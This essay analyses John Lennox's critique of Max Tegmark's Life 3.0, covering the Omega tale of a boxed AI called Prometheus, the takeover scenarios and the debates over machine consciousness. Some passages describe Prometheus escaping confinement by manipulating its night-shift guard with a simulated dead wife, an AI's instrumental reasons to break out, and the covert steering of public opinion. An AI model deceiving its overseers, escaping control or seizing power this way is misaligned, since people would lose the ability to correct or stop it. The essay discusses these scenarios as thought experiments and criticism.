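# John Lennox's reading of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 and its superintelligence scenarios

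## The two authors and Tegmark's stories about superintelligence

John Lennox is an Oxford mathematician and a Christian apologist, a writer who argues for Christian belief. Since 2020 he has written about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead. He has returned several times to *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, which opens with a short story about a company that takes over the world with the help of a superintelligent machine. Lennox shares some of the worries behind that story and thinks it strangely close to the Bible's Book of Revelation, but he does not share Tegmark's view of mind and life. Judging his reading first requires knowing Tegmark's stories in some detail, because it matters a good deal who holds the power in each.

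Both authors use a few technical terms. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as reading X-rays; Lennox uses the term for the AI that works today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at every intellectual task.

### The authors and their books

Lennox is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and president of the Oxford Centre for Christian Apologetics. Zondervan published his first book on AI, *2084* (2020), which was later expanded as *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2024). In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Lennox said that readers took a lot of interest in the book's comparison of Tegmark's scenarios with Revelation, and that this led him to write something that would make Revelation accessible, which became *God, AI and the End of History* (2025). His interest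 in Revelation is much older than his interest in Tegmark's scenarios. According to *Who Is, Who Was, and Who Is to Come*, the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies' account of a sermon he gave there, he has worked on Revelation for thirty years.

Tegmark was born in Stockholm in 1967 and is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became known for his work in cosmology. His earlier book, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), argues that matter and life have a solely mathematical basis, an argument New Left Review calls "not uncontroversial" in a hostile review of *Life 3.0*. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and he still leads it. His research has since moved towards machine learning.

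The title *Life 3.0* comes from a division of life into three stages. Bacteria (Life 1.0) get their bodies and behaviour from evolution. Humans (Life 2.0) also get their bodies from evolution, but they can rewrite much of their "software", for instance by learning French. Life 3.0 would design its body as well. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book contains little about redesigned hardware and is really about AI that rapidly rewrites its own software. The book's opening story certainly fits that description.

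### The tale of the Omega Team

The Omegas are a group inside a company that makes its money from narrow AI. Their colleagues see them as harmless dreamers, but they have secretly built Prometheus, an AI that is still poor at many things, including social skills, but very good at programming AI systems. They chose that skill because of a 1965 argument by the British mathematician Irving Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, Good wrote, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The Omegas know the plan is dangerous, but they go ahead because they believe someone less idealistic will do it first if they don't. Tegmark (2017) says physicists joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason.

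They start Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but vastly faster, and by ten it has redesigned itself once. Version 5.0, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds their performance benchmarks. By nightfall they are using version 10.0 to earn money.

The first source of income is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing recordings or labelling images. Prometheus can handle about half the categories of job. For each one it writes a small narrow AI program, which the Omegas run on rented Amazon computers under the names of invented workers. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours and the Omegas reinvest at once, so their money doubles every eight hours, or grows eightfold in a day. The growth stops at around $1 million a day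 because the marketplace has a limited number of jobs and taking more of them would draw attention.

The Omegas' cybersecurity specialist talks them out of making computer games their next product, although they reckon that $1 million of computing would buy a game that earns $250 million in a week. A game would need full access to a customer's machine, so they couldn't confine it. Confinement matters for the rest of the story because nobody on the team knows how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself. They keep it in a "box", a machine room without an internet connection, whose only output is messages and documents sent to a computer they control. They also box the programs it writes. The transcription program, for example, runs inside a simulated computer that lets one audio file in and one text document out, and they wipe its memory after every job.

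Films carry no such risk, since people can see what is in them. By Sunday night the Omegas are watching Prometheus's first animated feature, and the following Friday they open a streaming site where later episodes of each series cost 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. After two months the site overtakes Netflix, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day. Hired spokespeople say the films come from independent producers in remote places.

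The Omegas then invest the money in technology. Prometheus writes research reports, which the Omegas pass to human engineers at several sites, and each group believes the reports come from colleagues at another site. Within two years these engineers are building the best computer hardware the world has had, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus. The public sees only a boom, with a battery from South Korea that charges in under a minute, a cheap solar panel from Finland and a cancer drug in trials in California. The Omegas control all the firms behind these products through chains of intermediaries. Robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries, and the firms spend a good part of their profits hiring displaced workers for community projects.

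The Omegas then turn to politics. Within a year of Prometheus's launch they have opened free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. In a divided country, each faction gets its own channel, which appears to be separately owned. Until about two years after the launch, the channels mainly build trust, mostly by reporting local news well and exposing scandals. Many of the scoops come from Prometheus's real-time monitoring of the internet, though Prometheus has no internet connection and the tale does not explain how this works. The Omegas then begin trying to change people's views. Reports show who profits from old conflicts, popular shows include likeable characters from enemy nations, and free online courses lead viewers from one video to the next, each chosen to shift their opinions a little further.

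In Tegmark's story, support grows for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these already have respectable supporters, which is partly why they are useful. Their hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. Five of them weaken the state directly. Democracy gives the owners of the media more say over who governs, and responsible companies take over what the state gives up. Votes are also cheap to win, because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so a modest share of the profits is enough to make most people better off.

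Parties with the seven slogans win election after election with candidates Prometheus has picked. The companies set up a Humanitarian Alliance to coordinate their good works. Its budget grows larger than those of all governments combined, and many people come to feel more loyal to it than to their own country. It gradually takes on the role of a world government. A few dictators resist with force, and the Omegas have them toppled in coups and uprisings.

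The story stops here, with humans still in charge. Prometheus has supplied the plans, but only as an oracle that answers questions. The Omegas feared it might break out, so they refused to build robotic factories that it could control. A single group of people now rules the planet without voters knowing it, and Tegmark ends by asking what the group intends to do.

### How chapter 4 reopens the tale

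Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, takes up the question of world domination again in chapter 4. He first dismisses the gun-carrying robots of the *Terminator* films as silly and a distraction. A real takeover with AI, he argues, would need three steps:

1. People build human-level AGI.
2. They use this AGI to create superintelligence.
3. They use the superintelligence to take over the world, or they unleash it and it does so itself.

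Tegmark argues that none of these steps can be ruled out. Nobody has shown AGI to be impossible, and he holds that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on. An AGI could then design better AGI, up to the limits set by physics. For the third step, he argues that humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, and that something smarter could dominate humans in the same way. Tegmark admits that arguments this general are vague, and he returns to the story of the Omegas to add detail. The wording of the third step already allows for the two directions in which he takes that story.

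In one version of the story, the Omegas, or whoever seizes their technology, become tyrants. The chief executive may have had the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin all along, or power may corrupt him. Prometheus could read every message, listen to every call and watch every camera, and unlike today's intelligence agencies it could understand everything it collected. Little more would be needed to create a police state. The government makes everyone wear a "security bracelet" on the pretext of fighting crime and helping in medical emergencies. The bracelet reports the wearer's position, health and conversations, and injects a lethal poison if someone tries to take it off. It punishes lesser offences with electric shocks, or with chemicals that paralyse or cause pain. Tegmark thinks such a state would be almost impossible to overthrow, because the system would never refuse a monstrous order, as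 human police sometimes do.

The bracelet appears in chapter 4 but not in the opening tale, where the Alliance rules mainly by gratitude. This matters because Lennox has singled out the bracelet. Evangelicals Now's *AI 'scarily parallels Biblical prophecy'* (2025) reports on an article in *The Times* in which he cites from *Life 3.0* a totalitarian world government that requires everyone to wear one. That is a fair description of the chapter 4 version, in which people give the orders. A bracelet also appears in chapter 5, in a passage that Bloodworth (2018) quotes in a review of the book, but there a superintelligence gives the orders and most people are content with the arrangement.

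In the other scenario, Prometheus escapes. It would have reason to even if the Omegas had given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. The study guide SuperSummary quotes Tegmark's comparison, in which a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. Even if you wished the children well, you would try to escape, because teaching them everything through the bars would be far too slow. Gratitude to its makers would not hold Prometheus back either, just as people use birth control even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction.

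Tegmark offers several plots for the escape. In one, the weak point is the person guarding Prometheus. Prometheus works out from typing rhythms and spelling mistakes that the Omega on the night shift is Steve, a recent widower. It builds a likeness of his dead wife from her videos and writings, and she begs him from the screen to answer her, then to switch on the camera. Steve breaks the safety rules one at a time.

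Both directions assume a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, and both end with a single ruler. Tegmark says that experts dispute these two assumptions, and he shows how the story fails without them. If rival companies had similar software, competition would push the price of Mechanical Turk jobs down to almost nothing, and the Omegas would never make their first million. And an AGI that needed $1 million of computing for each hour of human-level work would make headlines, but nobody would use it to improve itself while human programmers were cheaper.

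Hanson does not think this goes far enough. He asks why anyone should expect one small team to find, and keep secret, a simple design that makes a machine better at everything, when technology has mostly advanced in small steps and leading teams have had only modest leads. Knowing that a team would stay ahead if it grew fast enough tells us little about whether any team will grow that fast. (He also says that Prometheus rises without vast hardware, but in Chapter 4 the Omegas use a great deal of hardware to make up for mediocre software.) His main objection is a good one against anyone who treats the Omega story as a prediction. It is weaker against Tegmark's stated reason for telling the story, which is that people should prepare for an extreme case if they cannot show it to be extremely unlikely.

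### Twelve long-run futures

Chapter 5 describes what the world might look like over the thousands of years after the takeover. The table follows Conn's (2017) summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, on the Future of Life Institute's website. Cyborgs are humans with machine parts, and uploads are human minds copied into computers.

| Future | Who is in control | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|
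| Libertarian utopia | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | They live beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence, openly | They live under strict rules that most approve of |
| Egalitarian utopia | No single ruler; property is abolished | They live in peace with cyborgs and uploads on a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence that interferes only to stop another from arising | They have robot helpers, but technology never advances past a certain point |
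| Protector god | A superintelligence, in hiding | They feel in charge of their lives, and many doubt that it exists |
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine a superintelligence | They gain great wealth and technology, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI | The AI gets rid of them |
| Descendants | AI | They die out gracefully and regard the AIs as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | A superintelligence | Some survive, and feel like animals in a zoo |
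| 1984 | A human surveillance state | They live under surveillance, with some AI research banned |
| Reversion | Humans, without advanced technology | They return to a life like that of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They wipe themselves out before superintelligence arrives |

In Tegmark's scheme, "1984" is a state run by humans that uses surveillance to stop anyone from ever building superintelligence. The name can wrongly suggest the bracelet state, in which a superintelligence watches everyone. A tyranny that ran on Prometheus would fall under "Enslaved god", as does the ending of the Omega tale. As the table entry shows, that scenario leaves much open, because the outcome depends on the people who control the machine.

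### What Tegmark wants from the stories

Tegmark does not offer these stories as forecasts. He tells readers to take the plots in chapter 4 with a grain of salt, and says they mainly show how little anyone knows. His evidence that the scenarios deserve attention is modest. For each one in that chapter, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility. The stories are thought experiments meant to make readers choose the future they want. Tegmark ends the opening tale by asking readers how they would like the real one to go, and calls it "a tale for us to write". In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) put the same questions to the public, including whether people want superintelligence at all and who should control it, and reported the first 14,866 responses. He thinks that asking what *will* happen wrongly treats the future as already settled.

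Since writing Life 3.0, Tegmark has campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 his institute published a poll in which three-quarters of American adults favoured strong regulation of AI development. In February 2026, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to put red lines for AI into law.

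## What Lennox accepts, and how he retells the story

### The futures he picks out

In his talks Lennox presents only a few of Tegmark's twelve futures, and his selection has changed. In 2020 he discussed four with the engineer Robert J. Marks in Mind Matters' *John Lennox: False Assumptions in the Hype over AI*, a podcast from the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design. He fairly described Tegmark's benevolent dictator, a superintelligence that everybody welcomes; the protector god, which behaves almost as a god and makes people happier; the enslaved god, which humans control and use to produce wealth and technology, for good or bad; and the conquerors, in which the superintelligence takes control, decides that humans are a threat and gets rid of them. He did not mention the future called "1984", a surveillance state run by people, although the title of his book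 plays on Orwell's novel.

In a Houston lecture, published as a transcript in December 2023, Lennox cut the list to three of what he called "about a dozen" scenarios. The first was the protector god, which he read out in almost the same words Conn uses. The second combined two of Tegmark's futures: the AI gets rid of humans, as in the conquerors scenario, and possibly keeps a few as pets in a little zoo. The third was the story of the Omegas, which is not one of the twelve. Its ending belongs under "enslaved god", the one human-run future that Lennox had named in 2020 and now left out.

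### What he grants

In the lecture, Lennox attributes these fears to some of the most distinguished minds of this generation, and he quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hinton worries that a system could escape control by writing code to modify itself, which is close to what the Omegas fear from Prometheus.

Lennox seems less sure how much weight this fear deserves. In 2020 he told Reese, who interviewed him for *Christianity Today*, that a superintelligence controlling the world was "sci-fi stuff". In a later interview with The Master's University, a Christian college in California, he said that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were scared of AI getting out of control, then called all of this speculation. In *2084 și revoluția AI*, the Romanian translation of the 2024 edition, Lennox (2025) still describes superintelligence as speculation.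 But the preface also reports a growing opinion that people should take its potential seriously and invest heavily in preventing the risks. A chapter on narrow AI covers the fear that AI could escape human control, the call by many industry leaders for a pause in research, and the case for laws on systems that behave in unforeseen ways. Lennox apparently does not think, then, that a system has to be superintelligent to escape human control.

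Lennox accepts that one power could gain economic and social control of the world, and he expects it to happen because he takes Revelation to predict it. But he also has an argument that does not rely on the Bible. After the Houston lecture, the host asked him whether a pause in AI development would let North Korea, or some very rich would-be ruler, get ahead. Lennox answered that agreements work when there are several roughly equal centres of power, because each side can respond to what the others do. Once one side has enough power, the others have nothing left to threaten it with. Hitler, he said, made treaties when he was weak and stopped bothering with them when he was strong. Lennox admitted that he knew no easy answer. His argument fits the tale of the Omegas well, since their seven slogans serve to weaken every rival centre of power, and by the end nobody could hold them to a promise.

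Lennox told Marks that he was also struck by how many of the scenarios raise the question of God, directly or indirectly, because the superintelligence essentially behaves like a god. Two of the twelve futures do have "god" in their titles, and Conn describes the protector god as essentially omniscient and omnipotent. But the superintelligences resemble God mostly in knowledge and power. An enslaved god, which people lock up and put to work, has little in common with the God of Christianity. Lennox connects the theme with *Homo Deus* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a title he translates as "the man who is God", though Harari's gods are upgraded humans rather than machines like Tegmark's.

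Marks had wondered why Tegmark chose the name Prometheus, and Lennox explained it. In Greek myth, Prometheus was a Titan who made humans from clay and defied the gods by stealing their fire to help humanity develop. Zeus chained him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver every day and it grew back every night. Lennox says the name therefore often stands for attempts to improve the human condition that end in tragedy, and notes that Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* *The Modern Prometheus*. That meaning fits the chapter 4 version, in which the AI breaks out, better than the opening tale, in which nothing has yet gone wrong for the inventors.

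### Who rules in Lennox's version

In the Houston lecture, Lennox gets an important detail of that tale wrong. He reads out the climax as "our planet was run by a single power called Prometheus". The words "called Prometheus" do not appear in *The Last Invention of Man*, the extract from Tegmark's book published in Nautilus. There, the single power is "amplified by an intelligence so vast" that life could flourish for billions of years. The intelligence is Prometheus and the power is the Omegas' organisation, as Tegmark makes clear in the preceding sentence by crediting the Omegas with the whole transition. Even Lennox's version goes on to the question of what "their plan" was, and "their" makes little sense if the ruler is a machine.

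The transcript contains mishearings, such as "Ross Pickard" for the MIT scientist Rosalind Picard. But a mishearing is less likely to explain two extra words, and Lennox had changed the story in a similar way in 2020. When he went through Tegmark's three steps to world domination for Marks, he gave the last one as unleashing the superintelligence to take over the world. He left out the other possibility in that step, that people use it to take over the world themselves. Marks also said that the AI in the tale takes over. Lennox didn't correct that, although he did correct Marks for calling the tale a separate novel when it is the opening of *Life 3.0*.

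A human tyranny that uses AI calls for different precautions than a tyranny of AI. In Tegmark's opening tale, the Omegas' safety measures work. Prometheus never escapes, and a handful of people secretly come to rule the planet. Better confinement would not help against this, and a more obedient machine would make it worse. Anything that stops a small group from owning so much might help, such as competition law, a free press or governments strong enough to inspect a company's computers. If Prometheus itself ruled, the safety measures would have failed, and the remedy would be to control such machines better or not to build them. Tegmark also tells that story, in chapter 4, but a listener in Houston would have taken the opening tale as a warning about a machine that escaped.

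Lennox then moves straight from the single power to the chapter 4 bracelet, which belongs to a different story, and presents it as one of the major characteristics of Prometheus. Early in the same lecture, he borrows a contrast from the critic Neil Postman that would have helped him here. Orwell feared oppression that a state imposes from outside, while Aldous Huxley feared oppression that people would come to love. Tegmark's opening tale, with its grateful public, is much closer to what Huxley feared, and the bracelet state is much closer to what Orwell feared. Lennox says that both are happening at once in today's culture, but his combined version of the stories keeps only the kind of oppression Orwell feared.

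He also describes the bracelet as a form of "economic control". In Tegmark's account it tracks, listens and punishes, but it is not used to restrict who may trade. The Omegas' economic control comes from owning the companies. Lennox went further in the interview with The Master's University, describing a ruler who fits people with "a bracelet or a mark" without which they cannot buy or sell, a rule that comes from Revelation.

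Lennox also makes a smaller mistake, placing Tegmark at Princeton instead of MIT in both the lecture and the interview with The Master's University. This doesn't affect his argument, but the mistake also appears in print. Muehlenberg (2025), in *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, quotes "Princeton physicist Max Tegmark" from page 334 of *God, AI and the End of History*. On the same page, Lennox says Tegmark suggests that people will soon be able to make superintelligences that may rule over them. Tegmark does not commit to that forecast in *Life 3.0*.

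It is harder to say whether the printed *2084* changes the tale in the same way. In an excerpt that Mind Matters published with the publisher's permission, Lennox (2020) does not mention Princeton. He places Tegmark's institute at MIT, which is much closer to the truth but still slightly wrong, because the institute is independent. One clue about who rules comes from a footnote in Costi's review of the 2020 edition, *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?*. It notes that page 215 refers to Prometheus alongside Orwell's Big Brother and Huxley's World Controllers, as examples of dystopias in which one man or a small elite has absolute power. So the first edition probably does treat the machine as the ruler, at least in passing. But the footnote is only a paraphrase, and it does not establish whether the book prints the altered sentence or joins the bracelet to the opening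 tale.

Lennox distinguishes the two dangers in a passage on AI worship that Muehlenberg quotes from the 2025 book. The people who control an AI system might manipulate its worshippers, or the system might get out of control. A few pages later he writes that control of the world will end up with "a single human despot". Tegmark's original tale, in which people are in charge, would therefore have suited Lennox's argument better than his own version.

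### The surveillance that already exists

Lennox worries most about what people will do with AI, a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. In the lecture he quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in the 1940s that the conquest of nature would mean a few hundred people ruling billions. In Mind Matters' *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084* (2020), an interviewer suggested that the biggest problem was powerful forces using machines to control people, rather than machines outsmarting them. Lennox agreed that this was "the much greater danger", because it comes from narrow AI already in use, particularly in China.

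His main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state keeps the Uyghur minority under constant watch. Cameras can now recognise people by the way they walk, even from behind, and Lennox says the authorities use such technology to control the population, re-educate it and strip it of its ethnic roots. In the first edition of *2084*, he also describes China's Police Cloud System. According to Paul Luckraft's review for *Prophecy Today*, this system monitors people to sort them into seven categories, and particularly to find those who "undermine stability". The expanded edition also gives surveillance more space than superintelligence. In the Romanian translation, the chapter on Big Brother and big data is about 45 pages long and the chapter on AGI about 30.

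The 2025 book adds examples from outside Xinjiang. Lennox writes that in 2021 Russia installed 200,000 cameras in Moscow that can recognise people in hats or masks. Officially, the cameras were meant to let passengers pay for the metro with their faces, but opposition politicians feared that the Kremlin wanted to track people. He also discusses China's social credit system, which he thinks could bring a global dictatorship closer "if and when" the state standardises it and extends it everywhere. He is surprised that many Chinese people seem to welcome the system as a way to improve their lives, and concludes that humans have a strong instinct to give up freedom for security. This is the Huxley half of the problem again, and the people who welcome the system are much more like the voters who are grateful to the Alliance than the prisoners of the bracelet.

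This is the best part of Lennox's case, because a reader can accept it without taking a view on whether AGI is possible. He uses "narrow" rather loosely. He defines narrow AI as a system that does only one thing, but he counts ChatGPT as narrow even though people ask it about almost anything. His example still works, because it relies on face recognition, which is narrow by any definition.

The word "greater" is more doubtful. A danger that already exists is more certain than one that may come later, but that does not make it larger. Xinjiang is one region under one government, and people elsewhere can still report what happens there and object to it. Tegmark's bracelet state covers the whole planet and might never fall, because it has no human police who could refuse an order. Lennox does show that a government can go a long way towards such a state with existing technology, and would have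 less left to build if a stronger AI came along.

He has also warned since 2020 that the West has all the equipment for the same kind of surveillance. The only difference, he told Mind Matters, is that it is "not (yet) under centralised state control"; large corporations hold it. In those early interviews, corporate control sounded like a limited protection, but by 2026 he was talking about the companies themselves as part of the danger.

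Klett's *AI could become a 'very dangerous master', warns John Lennox* (2026) reports on a conversation at a Christian conference that September. Lennox's main worry there was that young people would let language models do their reading for them, not that machines would rule. He compared AI to a sharp knife, which can save a life in surgery or take one, and said that Christians should work in AI research.

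Lennox had been sharper in June, in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. Mbah, in *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI, faith* (2026), reports Lennox's concern about the power that governments and technology companies gain by developing ever stronger systems. Lennox said that the people with this power agree AI needs some ethical control, but say they must continue the research to make it safe for everyone else. He called this a potential "colossal power grab". The Omegas reason in much the same way when they build Prometheus in secret because they trust themselves more than whoever might build it next.

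## Why Lennox doubts that machines will become a new form of life

Lennox's worries about surveillance and corporate power apply to AI that already exists, but Tegmark's scenarios depend on machines that far surpass people, and Lennox doubts much of what Tegmark says about them. His favourite example is a remark that he dates to the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2018, where Tegmark supposedly said of AI that "we're birthing a new form of life with unlimited potential for good or ill". In the excerpt from *2084*, Lennox calls this "rather grandiose" and asks whether such claims go far beyond what research has shown. He told Marks that Tegmark was guilty of "a bit of hype", and quoted Rosalind Picard, a fellow Christian who uses AI to help autistic children, as replying that an AI system is no more alive than Microsoft Word.

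The sentence does not appear in Amara's subtitles for Tegmark's talk at that conference, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, though he may have said it elsewhere. In the talk, he says that Life 3.0 "of course doesn't exist yet". According to MIT News, he has also told the BBC that AI is neither evil nor good but a tool that amplifies what people can do, which is close to Lennox's own comparison of AI with a sharp knife.

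Whether a machine could be alive depends partly on how life is defined. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". He leaves out cells because requiring them might exclude intelligent machines and extraterrestrials. In his account, a living thing copies information. A bacterium copies its DNA by arranging other atoms in the same pattern, without creating new ones.

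By this definition, Picard is right about today's software. People copy Word and chatbots, and neither program builds the computers it runs on. Even Prometheus, the AI in the opening tale, is a doubtful case, since human engineers build its hardware and it cannot copy itself out of its box. Tegmark has in mind a later machine that could copy itself and build its own hardware without human help. Lennox could grant that such a machine was alive in Tegmark's sense and still insist that the word normally means more, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what "alive" means. The word "unlimited" is harder to defend, because Tegmark himself says in *Life 3.0* that physics sets a ceiling on computing, although it is about 10³³ times higher than the current state of the art.

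### Simulated intelligence

Lennox wants people to take the word "artificial" literally. In the Houston lecture, he said that an AI system's diagnosis from an X-ray looks like the work of a conscious, intelligent person, but that the machine is neither conscious nor intelligent. He said more bluntly in the C.S. Lewis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, an interview recorded in 2022, that the machine doesn't think and only does what is built into its program. He had earlier told Mind Matters that any intelligence in its behaviour comes from the people who built and programmed it.

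Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. By this definition, a machine that reliably finds a disease has some intelligence, however it does so. A definition alone can't settle whether machines are intelligent, but this one suits the question of risk. The intelligence in the Omega story is like a simulated adding machine, which gives real sums, rather than a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet. A battery design that works is a real design even if nothing in the computer understood it.

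The claim that a machine's intelligence is really its programmer's has become hard to defend. In the TED talk, Tegmark describes AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that ignored 3,000 years of human Go games and became the world's best player by playing against itself. Its programmers wrote the learning procedure but could not have supplied the moves. In Houston, Lennox quoted Hinton's similar point that people design the learning algorithm but don't understand exactly how the resulting networks work. Yet later in the same lecture, Lennox said that the X-ray machine was only doing what its programmers had told it to.

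John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist who rejected the fundamentalist Christianity of his childhood, has a better version of the objection. In a discussion with Lennox, transcribed in The Singju Post's *God, AI and the Search for Meaning* (2025), he argues that the core of intelligence is the ability to ignore almost all the available information and pick out what is relevant. He says language models depend on people for this ability, because people assemble the training texts, connect information on the internet and give feedback on the answers. Vervaeke calls the models "parasitic zombies", though he adds that they can be very dangerous. Because he names a particular ability that machines lack, evidence can count for or against his claim. It is much harder to say what would count against Lennox's bare contrast between simulated and real intelligence.

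### Consciousness

In 2020 Lennox told Mind Matters that consciousness was the "huge barrier" to superintelligent machines. He reasoned that smart humans are conscious and nobody knows what consciousness is, so research has come no closer to building a smart machine. In Houston, he said that people who call machines conscious are talking nonsense, because nobody knows what consciousness is. He cited a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who want programs to behave intelligently but say they are not equipped to make programs conscious and could not tell whether they had succeeded.

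If nobody knows what consciousness is, however, nobody can be certain which machines lack it, yet Lennox says flatly that they all do. He may well be right about an X-ray program. But his barrier also requires that intelligence above some level be impossible without consciousness. The two occur together in humans, and Lennox believes that God joined them there, but neither point tells us whether intelligence can exist without consciousness elsewhere. His own X-ray example suggests that it can for at least one skilled task.

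Consciousness may not matter for a takeover. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that a person hit by a driverless car doesn't care whether the car has feelings. It makes a similar point about goals. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that its behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit a target, and it is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not machines can really want anything. Prometheus would need goals only in this sense to be dangerous.

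Tegmark also cares about consciousness, but for a different reason. Some of his colleagues would accept human extinction if AIs were worthy descendants. In his TED talk, Tegmark asks how anyone would know that these descendants weren't "unconscious zombies" that had tricked people into treating them as human. Lennox's doubts are therefore a serious problem for the future called "Descendants", and for any future in which people hope to live on as uploads. But even if Lennox is right, the conquerors and the Omegas would be just as dangerous.

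### Turing machines and Penrose

After the Houston lecture, someone asked Lennox whether AI could develop a mind, and part of his answer came from mathematics. He said that all computers, "past, present or future", can be simulated by a Turing machine, an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules, and it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. The Church–Turing thesis extends this to every procedure that a person could follow step by step. Lennox calls the thesis a brilliant piece of mathematics, but nobody has proved it, because it concerns an informal idea of what a procedure is. If no Turing machine can do a task, a faster computer won't help.

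Lennox is sympathetic to the view of Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician and Nobel laureate, that human minds can do things no computer can. Penrose relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. It applies to any consistent set of rules that a machine could follow and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about numbers that those rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that if a mathematician's own reasoning followed such a set of rules, she could construct the statement for her rules and see that it is true, although the rules cannot prove it. He concludes that her reasoning doesn't follow any such rules and that no computer could reproduce it.

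But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that her rules are consistent. Mathematicians make mistakes, and a set of rules that described a whole human mind might be far too complicated for anyone to check. She can safely say only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine that follows the rules can prove that too. Lennox himself told Vervaeke that the subject was "highly controversial".

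Even a sound version of the argument would give Lennox less than he needs. Penrose looks for the missing ingredient in undiscovered physics, so his argument rules out computer minds but not wholly physical ones. The Omegas also ask Prometheus to produce software, films, batteries and election plans, not to recognise the kind of truth Gödel described. But Tegmark's side assumes too much as well. The Future of Life Institute says physicists know that the brain is a powerful computer made of quarks and electrons, yet Penrose disputes that the brain is a computer.

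### Information and naturalism

Lennox thinks the hype is driven by naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, so that mind and life are wholly physical. He told Marks that "atheistic naturalism" had produced transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. As Lennox reconstructs the reasoning, mindless processes produced human intelligence and humans can now take over the process, so nothing stops humans from producing superhuman beings.

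Tegmark seems to be a naturalist, but the takeover stories don't depend on naturalism. A Christian can believe that God made a world in which suitably arranged matter can design batteries, just as Lennox believes that it can diagnose lung disease. Turing went further in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he argued that an almighty God could give a machine a soul. Lennox also concedes that everybody has presuppositions, and a belief can be true whatever worldview led someone to it.

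Lennox and Tegmark disagree most sharply about what follows from a point they both accept, that different materials can carry the same information. *Book Review*, a review of *2084* from Every Square Inch Ministries, paraphrases Lennox as arguing that because people can speak a message or write it on papyrus, vellum, paper or a screen, information is independent of the medium and is not itself material. The reviewer calls this a serious problem for AGI. In *Substrate-Independence*, Tegmark (2017) concludes instead that intelligence does not require flesh, blood or carbon atoms. He compares computation to a sound wave. To calculate how sound fades or echoes, a physicist needs to know its speed but not what air is made of. There has to be some gas, but any gas will do. Computation likewise needs matter, but any matter will do if engineers can arrange it into logic gates or something equivalent.

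Tegmark's argument works for computation. To extend it to intelligence, he also needs the premise that intelligence is only computation. Penrose denies this, and Vervaeke suspects that real intelligence requires a body with needs of its own. If intelligence means accomplishing goals, each new goal a machine accomplishes is some evidence for Tegmark's premise. Consciousness has no comparable test. Tegmark believes that it is the way information feels when something processes it in certain complex ways, and he says that if this is right, consciousness is substrate-independent too. He admits that nobody knows which principles the processing has to obey. By the end of the essay, however, he drops the condition that his theory is right and lists consciousness beside computation as a pattern for which "matter doesn't matter".

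A larger gap in Lennox's inference is that the papyrus and the screen show only that a message is not the same thing as any one piece of papyrus. They don't show that it could exist without any medium, or that it involves anything beyond nature. A wave crossing a lake isn't the same thing as the water molecules, which mostly bob up and down, and nobody thinks that waves refute naturalism. Lennox could try to fill the gap with an argument about meaning. Ink marks mean something only to a reader who knows the language, and a full chemical description of the ink would leave the meaning out. If a full physical description of the reader left it out too, that would be a problem for naturalism. Whether it would is a serious question in philosophy, but the ease of copying a message from paper to a screen doesn't answer it.

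The two men also mean different things by "information". Tegmark means a pattern measurable in bits, whether or not anyone understands it. He estimates that a person's DNA stores about a gigabyte and the connections in the brain about 100 terabytes. Lennox means something more like language, and anyone who already thinks of DNA that way will naturally look for a speaker. He told Vervaeke that the universe is "word-based", called the human genome the longest word we know, and connected both with the opening of John's Gospel.

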